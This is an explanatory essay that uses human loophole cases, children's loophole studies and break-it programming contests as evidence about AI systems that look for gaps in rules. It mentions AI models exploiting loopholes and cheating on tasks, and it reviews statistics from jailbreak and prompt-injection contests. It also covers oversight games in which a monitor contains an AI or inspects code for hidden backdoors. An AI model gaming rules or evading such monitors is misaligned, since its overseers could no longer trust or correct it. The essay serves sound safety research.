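# What human contests and experiments show about rule systems facing more capable loophole seekers

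## Why use people as stand-ins for AI systems that look for loopholes?

A rule system is any set of constraints meant to limit what someone can do, such as a tax code, software permissions, an airport checkpoint or a supervised exam. People regularly defeat rule systems that others built, and researchers in several fields have studied how. Those studies are now also useful to companies and governments that are writing rules, tests and safeguards for artificial intelligence, because they have to allow for AI systems that may find gaps the rule writers can't foresee. Nobody can observe such a system before it exists, so some of the evidence about what it might do has to come from people.

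One well-documented case of people exploiting a loophole comes from the Massachusetts state lottery. In January 2005 James Harvey, a student about to start his last term at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was comparing lottery games for an independent study project. He noticed that the top prize in one game, Cash WinFall, could not grow past $2 million. If nobody had won by then, the money "rolled down" into the smaller prizes and made them five to ten times bigger than normal. Harvey worked out within a few days that a ticket for a roll-down drawing was worth more than it cost, according to the state Inspector General's account, published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, as *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012). About 50 people put $20 each into his first betting pool, which turned $1,000 into roughly $3,000. Within a few years the group could buy 300,000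 tickets at a time.

In August 2010, the group bought some 700,000 tickets, enough to push the jackpot to $2 million and trigger the roll-down on its own, which lottery officials had concluded was impossible. It cashed in 860 of the 983 winning tickets worth $600 or more, according to The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012).

This was only partly a case of clever students outwitting a slow bureaucracy. The Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* notes that the Inspector General had found that the game worked as intended, since roll-down drawings were supposed to be more lucrative, and that the state made money from it. Lottery retailers, with the assent of some officials, also bent or broke rules to let the betting syndicates place such large orders. The Lottery had known about the syndicates for years and did little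 until a newspaper wrote about them.

### Designers, seekers and loopholes

A designer is a person or group that writes, builds or enforces a rule system, and a seeker is a person, group or AI system looking for a way to defeat it. Here, the Lottery was the designer and Harvey's group was the seeker.

A loophole lets someone reach a result the rule's designer meant to prevent, without breaking the rule as written or coded. The forced roll-down nearly fits this definition, although the officials had assumed that result would not happen rather than forbidding it. In evasion, the seeker breaks a rule and escapes enforcement, like an exam candidate whose hidden notes no invigilator finds. The shopkeepers who let syndicate members operate the ticket machines were closer to evasion, although some of the enforcers knew about it.

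Tax authorities routinely have to draw this line. The British government's *Tax gaps* (2025) describes tax avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law", and counts it separately from evasion. It attributes 14% of the tax that went uncollected in 2023–24 to evasion and 1%, or £0.7 billion, to avoidance. The 1% figure is weak evidence that loopholes hardly matter, because the breakdown rests partly on assumptions and expert judgement, and a scheme that no official has recognised as avoidance is presumably hard to count.

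*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) applies the legal sense of "loophole" to AI. In its experiments, a language model searches an old version of a real regulation for legal ways to get an outsized payoff. A second model then checks whether each method it finds uses the same loophole that regulators later closed with an amendment, which the paper calls a patch. This setup assumes that the patch comes later, and designers do often learn of a loophole when somebody uses it. In Massachusetts, learning this way led to an embarrassing report and a public apology from the State Treasurer. With a powerful AI system the consequences could be much worse, so designers would like to find loopholes before the system uses them.

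They can't do it just by writing carefully. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audited the airline and retail policies that one test gives to AI agents, and found 17 places where the text was silent or allowed more than one valid reading. The paper uses "loophole" more loosely than the definition above, since an agent can fall into one of these gaps without trying to get around a rule. Still, 17 gaps is a lot for one test's rules, and they exist regardless of how capable the loophole seeker is.

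*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made an early case for what can be called the human proxy, a study of people used as evidence about AI systems that researchers cannot yet study, or cannot study safely. AI safety experiments at the time often used simple video games and toy worlds, while the hard questions concerned arguments in ordinary language about what people value. The paper therefore proposed experiments in which people play the part of the AI agents. Its main example was debate, in which two agents argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. The paper suggested, only as an intuition, that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. If so, whether a safeguard holds depends on the gap in ability between the two sides, and a test with evenly matched people could miss the failure.

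Part of the 2019 reasoning is out of date, because AI systems now do far more than play video games, and researchers can watch them exploit loopholes, and sometimes plainly cheat, on the tasks they are given. But developers still have to finish writing safeguards for a superhuman seeker, an AI system that finds loopholes better than the best people do, before they can observe one.

### Skill, motive, time and information

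Why did the students win? There are at least four answers, and the lottery case contains some of each.

One factor is the capability gap, which is the difference between the two sides in the skills a contest needs. For most of the Cash WinFall story, it seems to have been small. The Inspector General identified four syndicates that had discovered the value of betting heavily on roll-downs. A student did the calculations in days, and the Lottery could surely have hired someone to do the same. The forced roll-down, which officials had considered and wrongly ruled out, looks like the only case where the loophole seekers were simply better at the problem.

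The two sides differed much more in motive. Harvey ran the pool nearly full-time for seven years, and The Tech describes a biomedical researcher in a rival group who quit his job to play. The Lottery, meanwhile, earned money on the tickets the syndicates bought. One Lottery supervisor asked in an email how to "become part of the club" after retiring.

Exploiting a loophole can also take a lot of time and many people. The rules did not allow computer-generated betting slips, so the MIT group filled in its slips by hand, oval by oval. It searched for shops willing to tie up a clerk for hours, and it kept boxes holding millions of losing tickets for the tax auditors. "It was really a grind," Harvey told the investigators, according to The Tech. Very little of this work took mathematical talent, but it did take dozens of people at the start, two or three committed partners later on, and $17 million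 to $18 million in bets over the life of the game.

The last advantage is information, because the seeker can study the rules after the designer has committed to them. Harvey went to Lottery headquarters to ask for the game's administrative bulletins. Nobody could find them, but an official who knew the technical side of the game talked to him, which bolstered his analysis. The Lottery made poor use of its own information. Its finance department approved the extra ticket sales in August 2010 without telling the employees who predicted jackpots for the public.

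The mixture of understanding, effort, motivation and tools varies from case to case. In 1984 Michael Larson, who had repaired air conditioners and driven an ice cream truck, won $110,237 on the American game show *Press Your Luck*. He had recorded the programme at home and studied the tapes for weeks, until he saw that the supposedly random lights on the game board followed five patterns. He then practised his timing for months with the pause button. The producers already knew about the patterns and had accepted the risk, so Larson's advantage came from patience, a strong wish for money and a video recorder rather than a better understanding of the board. The network found that he had broken no rule and paid him.

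A study that records only who won doesn't separate these advantages, which makes it hard to reason from people to AI because each advantage carries over differently. Motive matters only if the AI system has a goal that the rules obstruct, or behaves as though it had one. Time and numbers probably matter more for AI than for people, since a developer can run many copies of one system at once (though the defenders can run copies too). Any seeker, human or not, has the advantage of moving second, and a designer can reduce it by keeping some rules secret or changing them often. People are the poorest stand-ins on skill, because a study of people can't include a seeker more skilled than the best human.

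The remedies also differ. If patient players can beat a lottery, its operator can hire a patient statistician to look for the flaw first. A designer facing a loophole seeker more skilled than any person can't hire someone to match it, and would have to rely on other AI systems or on rules that withstand attacks the designer can't foresee.

Human successes at finding loopholes are much stronger evidence about what AI systems could do than human failures are. If a man with a video recorder can beat a game board, a more skilled seeker with the same access and motive presumably can too. But a superhuman seeker might still beat something that a thousand people failed to beat. How far the analogy holds beyond this depends on the particular finding.

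### Loopholes between parents and children

Most loopholes are far more ordinary than Cash WinFall, and psychologists have begun to study them as a normal part of dealing with other people. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. In one of their examples, a girl whose mother does not want to see anything on the floor heaps her toys on the bed. The parents reported that 45% of the children used loopholes of this kind and that another 15% used to. On average, the habit began between the ages of five and six, peaked at seven or eight and faded at nine or ten. While it lasted, children used loopholes anywhere from once every few days to once every few weeks.

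These figures depend on parents' memories and on their ability to tell a loophole from honest confusion. Some parents said their child first used a loophole at age two, which the researchers thought unlikely.

Refusing a request is simpler than finding a loophole in it, but the researchers proposed that children use loopholes because the consequences are milder. They gave 55 adults short stories in which a child complied with a parent's request, ignored it or found a loophole in it, and asked how much trouble the child would get into. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults rated the expected trouble roughly two-thirds of a point lower for loopholes than for defiance, and expected the parent to be less upset by about the same amount. They also expected the parent to find loopholes funnier than either alternative. Results from a pilot with 20 children aged four to ten pointed the same way, with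 a larger difference among the older children, but the sample was too small to show how this understanding develops.

A later paper, *Loopholes: A window into value alignment and the communication of meaning* (Bridgers et al., 2025), reports three studies of people in general rather than children. Loopholes were widespread, and people used them mostly with equals or superiors. People reliably distinguish loophole use from both compliance and non-compliance. They predict that others are most likely to exploit a loophole when the parties' goals conflict and refusing would also have bad consequences. Someone who shares the designer's goal, or who can refuse without consequences, has no need for a loophole.

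People expect a loophole to bring less trouble than open refusal, but the difference shrinks when a moral violation is involved. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, assigned 360 adults to read either neutral stories or stories involving a moral violation. In one neutral story, a man's housemate doesn't want balls bounced in the kitchen, so the man keeps bouncing his in the living room. In a moral one, a man's friend tells him to put back a neighbour's package, so he returns it and takes a different one. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the neutral stories expected a loophole to bring 1.1 points less trouble than open refusal, though still 4.3 points more than compliance. In the moral stories, the difference between loophole and refusal shrank to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. In a second experiment, 150 people compared the two directly.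 The moral setting again mattered, but participants did not judge loopholes to be worse than refusal.

These studies measure what people report or expect, not how good anyone is at finding loopholes. Their most useful feature for the question of AI may be who the seekers were. A six-year-old is less capable than a parent in almost every way, but still finds loopholes because ordinary language leaves room for them. The parent's greater ability helps afterwards, since the parent can usually see exactly what the child has done and reword the request. A seeker more capable than the rule's designer could prevent this kind of repair, because the designer might never notice the loophole.

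The 2021 paper also sketches how the search might work. A listener first infers what the speaker wants, then predicts how well that outcome would suit the listener. If it would suit them badly, the listener searches through the other things the words could mean, giving more weight to useful meanings, and acts on one of those instead. The researchers offered this as a plan for a formal model and had not yet tested it. The plan does not obviously require a human listener, but Bridgers and colleagues wrote that machines of the time did not misunderstand goals on purpose. Other researchers have since tested language models directly. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) draws on 36 of the group's stories, on the reasoning that a model has to identify an ambiguity before it can exploit it.

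### Four bodies of human evidence

Evidence about parents and children is a poor guide to contests in which the seeker searches hard and the designer tries to keep up. Four other kinds of evidence resemble such contests more closely. Hacking contests pit people against computer systems under a time limit and keep score, so they can show how success changes with skill, hours and tools. In speedrunning, players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Dated public records show which loopholes they found in code that often stayed the same for years, and so how long a loophole can go unnoticed. Studies of exam cheating examine evasion of rules that everybody understands, and can estimate how many candidates cheat and what share of them supervisors catch. In red-team exercises, an organisation authorises people to attack its own defences, for instance by carrying test weapons through a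 checkpoint. These exercises can measure how often attacks succeed against guards doing their ordinary jobs.

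## How is the gap between a rule's designer and its seeker measured?

Researchers infer a capability gap from contest results because they can't observe it directly. They use how often the seeker succeeds, how long the first success takes, or a rating computed from many wins and losses. All of these measures also depend on things other than skill, such as how many tries the seeker gets, so the same contest can look one-sided or evenly matched depending on which measure a researcher picks.

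### Break rates

A break rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of rule systems that fall, and the two can be far apart. Suppose that each attempt on a system has a 4% chance of success, roughly what seekers achieved in one contest over language models, and that no attempt affects another. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.96^50, or about 0.13, so at least one of them succeeds about 87% of the time. For a chance p per attempt and k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

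1 − (1 − p)^k

A supermarket can tolerate shoplifters who succeed in 4% of attempts, but for someone guarding a secret the relevant figure is 87%, because the first success reveals the secret.

Published break rates often don't make clear whether they measure success per attempt or over many attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined how researchers compare techniques for getting AI models to break their rules. In one published comparison, a new technique succeeded on 89% of its goals and an older one on 31%, but the new technique had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the older one had only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which technique is better. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival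 on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to misdirect 13 AI models through the material the models were reading. The contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because contestants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit. Every model was broken at least once, so the break rate by model was 100%.

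Someone also has to decide which attempts count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which seekers actually break each of two systems half the time, and an automatic judge classifies 80% of the results from each correctly. If the judge mostly errs by counting failures as successes on one system and by missing successes on the other, the measured break rates can be 60% and 46%, even though the systems are equally weak.

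### When attempts are not independent

The 87% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and they rarely are. If a burglar has 25 keys and one fits the door, each key has a 4% chance of being the right one, but a burglar who tries them in turn is certain to get in by the 25th. If instead 4% of the locks on a street open to any key and the rest open to none of the burglar's keys, a try at a random door also has a 4% chance of success, but 50 tries at that door still have only a 4% chance. A 4% success rate per attempt is therefore compatible with anything from a 4% to a 100% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

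A seeker's attempts in real contests are not fully independent, and this can help either side. Seekers learn from their failures, which improves their later attempts, but if a system lacks the weakness they are looking for, every attempt to exploit it will fail. Locking an account after three wrong passwords also makes attempts dependent, since early failures prevent later tries, and this helps the designer.

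Repeated attempts reduce the average failure rate more slowly when some problems are much harder than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied records of AI models making many attempts at 128 maths problems, and of many attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them usually shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a few cases with a tiny chance of success per attempt were still likely to be unsolved long after the rest had been solved.

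A small calculation shows how the two patterns differ. On one system with a 4% chance of success per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails falls tenfold with about every 57 further attempts. Across many systems whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1). Reducing that average from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900 further attempts, and the next tenfold reduction takes 9,000.

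The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same effect in a small test. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports attacks with five different goals on an AI agent. Their average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25. If each attempt had been independent, with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others.

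The public contest has a similar pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the best-defended model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and about 60 succeeded. Those successes covered 13 of the contest's 37 scenarios, whereas 60 successes spread at random would have covered about 30. Part of the difference may come from uneven effort, since contestants could choose their targets.

Preparation can also change the success rate per attempt. In the CAISI test, the strongest attack from an existing collection succeeded 11% of the time against one model. A red team then developed attacks specifically for that model, which had not changed, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used during development. A break rate therefore depends on the seeker and its preparation as well as on the system, and a low rate may only mean that nobody has tried very hard yet.

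### Time and cost to the first break

Time to first break is useful when nobody can count the attempts, as with software that thousands of strangers probe in private. If attempts arrive steadily and each has the same independent chance of success, the time to first break follows an exponential distribution. A system that has survived a year is then as likely to be broken tomorrow as it was on its first day.

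*Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded undergraduates attacking a networked computer system. It proposes that an attack has three phases. In the first, the attackers are still learning, and breaches are rare and owe more to luck than to skill. In the second, they work through standard methods and are much more likely to succeed. In the third, they have run out of standard methods and have to invent new ones, so their chance of success falls again. The times between breaches in the second phase looked exponentially distributed. If the hypothesis is right, a test that ends during the learning phase will make a system look safer than it is.

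Something like a learning phase also appears in commercial software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) dated the first publicly reported exploitable flaws in 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the first flaw took longer to appear than the second took to follow it, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was about 1.5. The usual expectation is the reverse, because the easiest flaws are still there to find when software is released.

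The researchers attributed this mainly to attackers' familiarity with the product rather than to its quality. Releases that reused old code had shorter waits, even though that code had been in use for years. Attackers were not faster when they could read the code, since open-source releases lasted a median of 115 days and closed-source ones 98. So a system may stand for months because it is well built or only because it is new.

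These dates are also dates of public reports, so a flaw that somebody found early and used quietly is recorded late or never, which makes software look stronger. Systems that nobody has broken have no time to first break, and leaving them out of an average makes the class look weaker. Calendar time also doesn't account for the number of seekers. A thousand people working for one day put in about as much effort as one person working every day for nearly three years.

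Counting hours and money solves some of this, provided discovery and use are counted separately. In the Cash WinFall case, players found the loophole in days and exploited it for years. For AI systems, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that the same number of responses can take very different amounts of computation. Designers often care most about the time and money required, because seekers who calculate that a loophole would take more to exploit than it is worth will be deterred.

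### Elo ratings

An Elo rating places many players on one scale, so that a researcher can predict how two of them would fare without having seen them meet. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for chess. When a player faces an opponent whose rating is D points higher, the player's expected share of wins, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16 to 1, so the weaker player wins about 24% of games. At 400 points the odds are 10 to 1, and the weaker player wins about 9%. Every further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

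Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. A hacker with a high rating among students can't be compared with one rated among professionals until some students and professionals have competed against each other.

The formula also assumes that gaps add up. If Ann beats Bob at odds of 3 to 1, and Bob beats Carol at 3 to 1, Ann should beat Carol at 9 to 1. This assumption fails completely in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one option and loses to another. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), such cycles appear even in records of human chess, and adding near-copies of one player to the pool can quickly make Elo's predictions worse.

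Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can misrank players even without cycles. Suppose that Ann beats both Bob and Carol 55% of the time, while Bob beats Carol 95% of the time. Bob gets a higher rating than Ann, although she usually beats him, because his wins against Carol give him more wins overall in a full round of games. The same could easily happen in rule systems, where a seeker who easily defeats weak safeguards may be rated above one who is slightly better against strong ones.

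### Separate ratings for guarding and evading

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. It gave each AI model two ratings, one as the guard, who enforces the rules, and one as the seeker, whom the paper calls Houdini. A chess player needs only one rating because a strong player is strong with either colour, but a model could be good at only one of these roles. The models played one another in both roles, and the paper chose the ratings whose Elo predictions best matched the results.

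The researchers then related each of these ratings to a model's general ability, g. Their model has a floor, a slope and a ceiling:

```
E(g) = E1                 if g ≤ g1
E(g) = E1 + α(g − g1)     if g1 < g < g2
E(g) = E2                 if g ≥ g2
```

E is the rating in one role of one game. Below the threshold g1 a player is too weak to play, as a toddler is at chess, and small gains in ability make no difference. Above g2 the player has mastered the game, so more ability adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between g1 and g2, each extra point of general ability adds α points to E. If α is 0.5 in both roles and the game favours neither side, a seeker with a 400-point lead in general ability has only a 200-point lead in the game, and the guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

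The researchers first tested this on Counting-to-21, a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever says "21" wins. They asked language models to write programs that play the game, then had the programs compete against one another. The ratings had the predicted shape: flat among the weakest models, then rising, then flat again once models had found the best strategy. The fit was looser at the lower end.

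They then fitted the same kind of curve to four games meant to resemble supervision, leaving out the floor or ceiling where the data could be fitted without one. The slopes differed a good deal between games.

| Game | The guard's job | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Seeker's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them | Rises, and faster than the seeker's | Rises |
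| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated crisis | Rises | Roughly flat |

So making both sides more capable by the same amount would tend to help the guard in three of these games and the seeker in Backdoor Code. How much ability affects a side's rating can also vary within a game. In Debate, the judge's rating rose with ability on three sets of questions, but on another set neither side's rating changed much. The researchers concluded that a good supervision game should favour the guard at the start and reward the guard's ability more than the seeker's.

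The 14 models, all now old, had general scores from 1103 to 1377, a narrow range of 274 points. The fitted lines may not continue outside that range.

### Why one contest cannot isolate the gap

Win rates can misrepresent the capability gap between two players, as the game counting-to-21 shows. The player who goes first can win by saying "1" and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. If both players are perfect, there is no capability gap, but the one who starts wins every game. Anybody who saw only the results would conclude that the starter was far more skilled.

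Contests over rules have the same problem in a less obvious form. On the sloping part of the curves of Engels and colleagues, the seeker's lead in rating points is made up like this:

seeker's lead = the task's tilt towards the seeker + (seeker's slope × seeker's ability) − (guard's slope × guard's ability)

One contest gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose a guard stops 24% of attempts, which corresponds to a 200-point lead for the seeker. If both slopes are 1, the guard and seeker could be equally able in a task that favours the seeker by 200 points. The task could instead be even and the seeker 200 points more able, or the task could favour the guard by 200 points and the seeker could be 400 points more able. The best remedy depends on which of these is true. In the first case, the designer would do best to change the task, since the guard is already as able as the seeker.

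A 50% win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often random play wins. In the Debate game, a judge who flips a coin picks the right side half the time, so 50% is no better than chance. Random players almost never win the other three games, so 50% would be impressive there.

Swapping the roles is one way to separate the players' skill from the task's tilt towards one role. For example, Alice might win 24% of the time when she guards against Ben, while Ben wins 50% of the time when he guards against Alice. If ability counts equally in both roles, the task favours the seeker by 100 points and Ben is 100 points better than Alice. These advantages add up to 200 points in the first contest and cancel out in the second. But Engels and colleagues found that ability often does not count equally in both roles, in which case a researcher needs many players of different strengths on each side.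 Most real cases don't allow even the simple swap. Harvey, for example, never designed a game in which the Massachusetts Lottery could look for loopholes.

### What a general score leaves out

All this also assumes that somebody can measure general ability. Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers call the ratings a reasonable but imperfect measure, and suspect that some of the misfit in Counting-to-21 arose because voters reward answers they like rather than intelligence. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) defines the gap more directly, as the difference between two models' scores on a benchmark test after a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends. But any fixed test has a maximum score, and two systems that both reach it look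 equal even if one is much more capable.

A model's general capability score may also be only weakly related to how well it resists attack in a particular contest. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often contestants broke each of 13 models with its score on a test of hard science questions. Higher-scoring models were broken slightly less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been chance. Two models scored about 85% on the test, yet contestants broke one in 8.5% of attempts and the other in 4.8%. Some developers' more capable models did resist better than their less capable ones, and the researchers think that the model family and how its developer trained it matter more than raw capability.

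Choosing a measure for people is even harder. Researchers can record years of experience, exam marks or past results in similar contests, but each covers only part of what a seeker needs to find loopholes.

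## What happens when one group builds a system and another tries to break it?

Because people's ability is hard to measure, researchers can instead draw designers and seekers from the same pool, so that neither side is more capable on average. Computer scientists at the University of Maryland did roughly this in a series of programming contests called Build It, Break It, Fix It. Teams wrote programs to the same specification and then tried to break one another's.

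*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) reports on three of these contests, held in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams in all. Of those teams, 115 both built a working program and attacked other teams' programs. A given breaker could still be much better than a given builder, but since the two sides were mostly the same people, the breakers' overall success must have come largely from something other than greater capability.

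### How the contest works

Each of the three phases lasts about two weeks. In the first, teams write a program to a published specification in any programming language, and the organisers test whether it works and how fast it runs. The task in spring 2015 was a log of who enters and leaves the rooms of an art gallery. Only someone with the right key should be able to read or alter the log. That autumn, the task was a bank and a cash machine that communicate over a network the attacker controls. In 2016, it was a database whose users decide who else may see or change their data.

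In the second phase, teams download every working program, including its source code, and look for flaws. Builders may not disguise their code. Each breaking team sees the programs in a different random order, so that they get roughly equal attention. To claim a flaw, a team must submit a test that demonstrates it, which an automatic judge then checks. To prove that a gallery log leaks, for example, the team has to state the contents of a log it was not supposed to be able to read. For ordinary bugs, the judge runs the test on both the target and the organisers' own reference program, and accepts it only if the reference program passes and the target fails. Over the three contests, the judge accepted 14,010 of 32,246 tests.

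In the last phase, builders see the tests that exposed flaws in their programs and may repair the programs. If one repair makes a program pass several of these tests, the tests count as one flaw. The organisers check by hand that each repair corrects only one flaw, since a builder could otherwise combine several corrections and present them as one.

In these contests, a program earned 50 points for each required test it passed, 25 for each optional one and up to 50 for each speed test. Its builders lost 25 points for each ordinary bug, 50 for each crash that corrupted memory and 100 for each other security flaw. The team that found a problem gained the points the builders lost, and if several teams found the same one, they split the points equally.

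Parker and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary teams whose programs take 4, 5 and 9 seconds on the only speed test. The fastest team gets 50 points, the slowest gets none, and the middle team gets 50 × (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 40.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Optional test | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Speed | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Score before the attacks | 300 | 315 | 250 |
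| Lost to flaws | −100 | −25 | −100 |
| Final building score | 200 | 290 | 150 |
| Breaking score | 100 | 50 | 75 |

Teams 2 and 3 both find the security flaw in Team 1's program, so they split the points and get 50 each. Team 3 also finds an ordinary bug in Team 2's program, which brings its total to 75. But Team 1 wins the breaking prize with a single find, because it is the only team to notice the security flaw in Team 3's program and so keeps all the points for it. Splitting points this way rewards teams for looking where others haven't and gives them no reason to share their finds.

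The repair phase worked less well than the organisers had hoped. Many builders didn't bother with it, perhaps because they had no chance of a prize, and their repairs covered only 23% to 45% of the accepted tests, depending on the contest. Nobody could therefore say how many distinct flaws most programs had, and the researchers mainly analysed whether breakers had found any security flaw in a program at all. Where builders did make repairs, the overlap was large. In the gallery contest, 375 repairs took care of 2,252 tests, about six for each flaw. (Researchers can use overlaps like this to estimate how many flaws everybody missed.)

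The contest's own rules had a loophole in 2016. A quirk in how they defined security flaws let breakers make an ordinary bug look like a security flaw worth four times as much. The organisers noticed only after the contest had ended, and reclassified the bugs for their analysis.

### Which programs fell, and to whom

Breakers found security flaws in nearly all the cash machine programs but in a much smaller share of the gallery logs. The researchers suggest this was because attackers could interact with the cash machine while it was running, which gave them more opportunities to attack.

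In the best-known result, Parker and colleagues found that programs written in C or C++ were 11 times more likely to have a reported security flaw than programs in type-safe languages such as Java and Go, after allowing for differences such as team size and the contest they were written for. C and C++ let programmers manage the computer's memory directly, which makes programs fast but allows some mistakes to corrupt the memory. Type-safe languages have built-in checks that rule out most of these mistakes.

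This figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. Breakers found security flaws in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs (81%), so the odds were 17 to 4. Dividing those odds by 11 would give a type-safe program about a 28% chance of having a reported flaw, which is about a third of the C and C++ rate, not an eleventh. The ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 50.

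Memory errors explain part of the difference. A third of the C and C++ programs had one, and no program in any other language did. But breakers also found security flaws in all seven C and C++ cash machine programs, none of which had a reported memory error. Teams chose their own languages, so the choice may partly reflect what kind of programmers they were.

Larger breaker teams found more security flaws, about 1.2 more for each additional member. Reading code for flaws is easy to divide up because team members can read different programs at the same time. Larger builder teams also seemed to write safer programs, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

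Breaking teams that had also built a working program found about four more security flaws than the others, though the confidence interval runs from almost no difference to nearly eight flaws. Working on the problem themselves may have taught them where others were likely to go wrong. They may also simply have been better programmers, since only 26 of the 141 breaking teams had not built a working program, and 18 of those had tried and failed.

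Neither years of programming experience nor specialised bug-finding software had a clear effect on teams' success at breaking systems. The researchers' final model explained only a fifth of the variation in how many security flaws teams found. Much of the rest may come from skill that a questionnaire doesn't measure.

The two sides seem to have been about equally able, but the breakers often succeeded because they could read the source code and moved second, after the builders had committed themselves. Dozens of teams could also examine each program, and only one had to succeed. The breakers didn't have more time. In the gallery contest, a team had two weeks to write its own program and another two to look through as many as 61.

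### Slips and misunderstood concepts

To learn why developers introduced flaws, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, spent about six months reading 94 of the 142 programs from these contests and an earlier one in 2014. They identified 182 distinct vulnerabilities by studying 866 successful exploits against those programs and searching the code themselves.

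They separated slips from failures of understanding. In a slip, the builders know what to do and how to do it, but make a programming error. One team wrote code to reject any message the bank had already seen, but forgot to record incoming messages, so the check never caught anything. Only 21% of programs contained a slip.

Failures of understanding were much more common, and 78% of programs had at least one. Half of all programs lacked some protection, usually one whose need wasn't obvious. For example, many builders of the gallery log knew to encrypt it so that outsiders couldn't read it, but didn't realize that outsiders could still alter it. Other teams chose a suitable protection but misapplied it. One sealed each log entry separately, which stopped an attacker from editing an entry but not from deleting or reordering entries.

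Training helped surprisingly little. About three-quarters of the teams had just taken a series of online courses in computer security, with lectures covering every protection the tasks needed, but 55% of those teams left out at least one of the less obvious ones. The researchers saw no difference between people who had taken the courses and people who hadn't, or between more and less experienced programmers.

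Complexity mattered more, at least for slips. Teams made almost seven times as many slips in the database task, which needed nine different access checks, as in the cash machine task. Teams that wrote their security code once and reused it made about a third as many slips as teams that repeated it in several places. One team wrote its access checks four times, and when it found a mistake, it corrected only one copy.

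Rival teams exploited 38 of the 39 slips, but only 71% of the 143 flaws that came from misunderstanding. The researchers rated none of the slips as hard to exploit, but about a third of the misunderstanding flaws. So an ordinary search by equally capable opponents finds nearly all the careless errors but misses many of the flaws that come from misunderstanding.

The 42 vulnerabilities that no rival exploited were probably within the contestants' abilities. Two researchers found them by reading the code, but they had months, knew the tasks closely and didn't need to build a working attack. Some would have taken many attempts to exploit, and contestants had little reason to make those attempts while easier points were available. A more capable or more patient seeker would presumably find more of them.

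These 42 also affect how to interpret the survival of the remaining programs. Contestants demonstrated no security flaw in 57 of the 142 programs and broke the other 60%. That 60% is a minimum for the share of programs that were insecure. It also excludes flaws that the researchers would not have recognised, which matter most when the seeker is superhuman. Security experts already understood every kind of flaw in the study.

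### Short deadlines and trained amateurs

The builders had two weeks to write a secure program, and with more time they would presumably have left fewer flaws. The breakers also had only two weeks, and they had many more programs to work on. Outside contests, the deadlines are usually less equal. Once a company ships a product, strangers can study it for years, but the company can also repair it during that time. The builders couldn't make repairs while the attacks were under way. It isn't clear which side a longer contest would favour.

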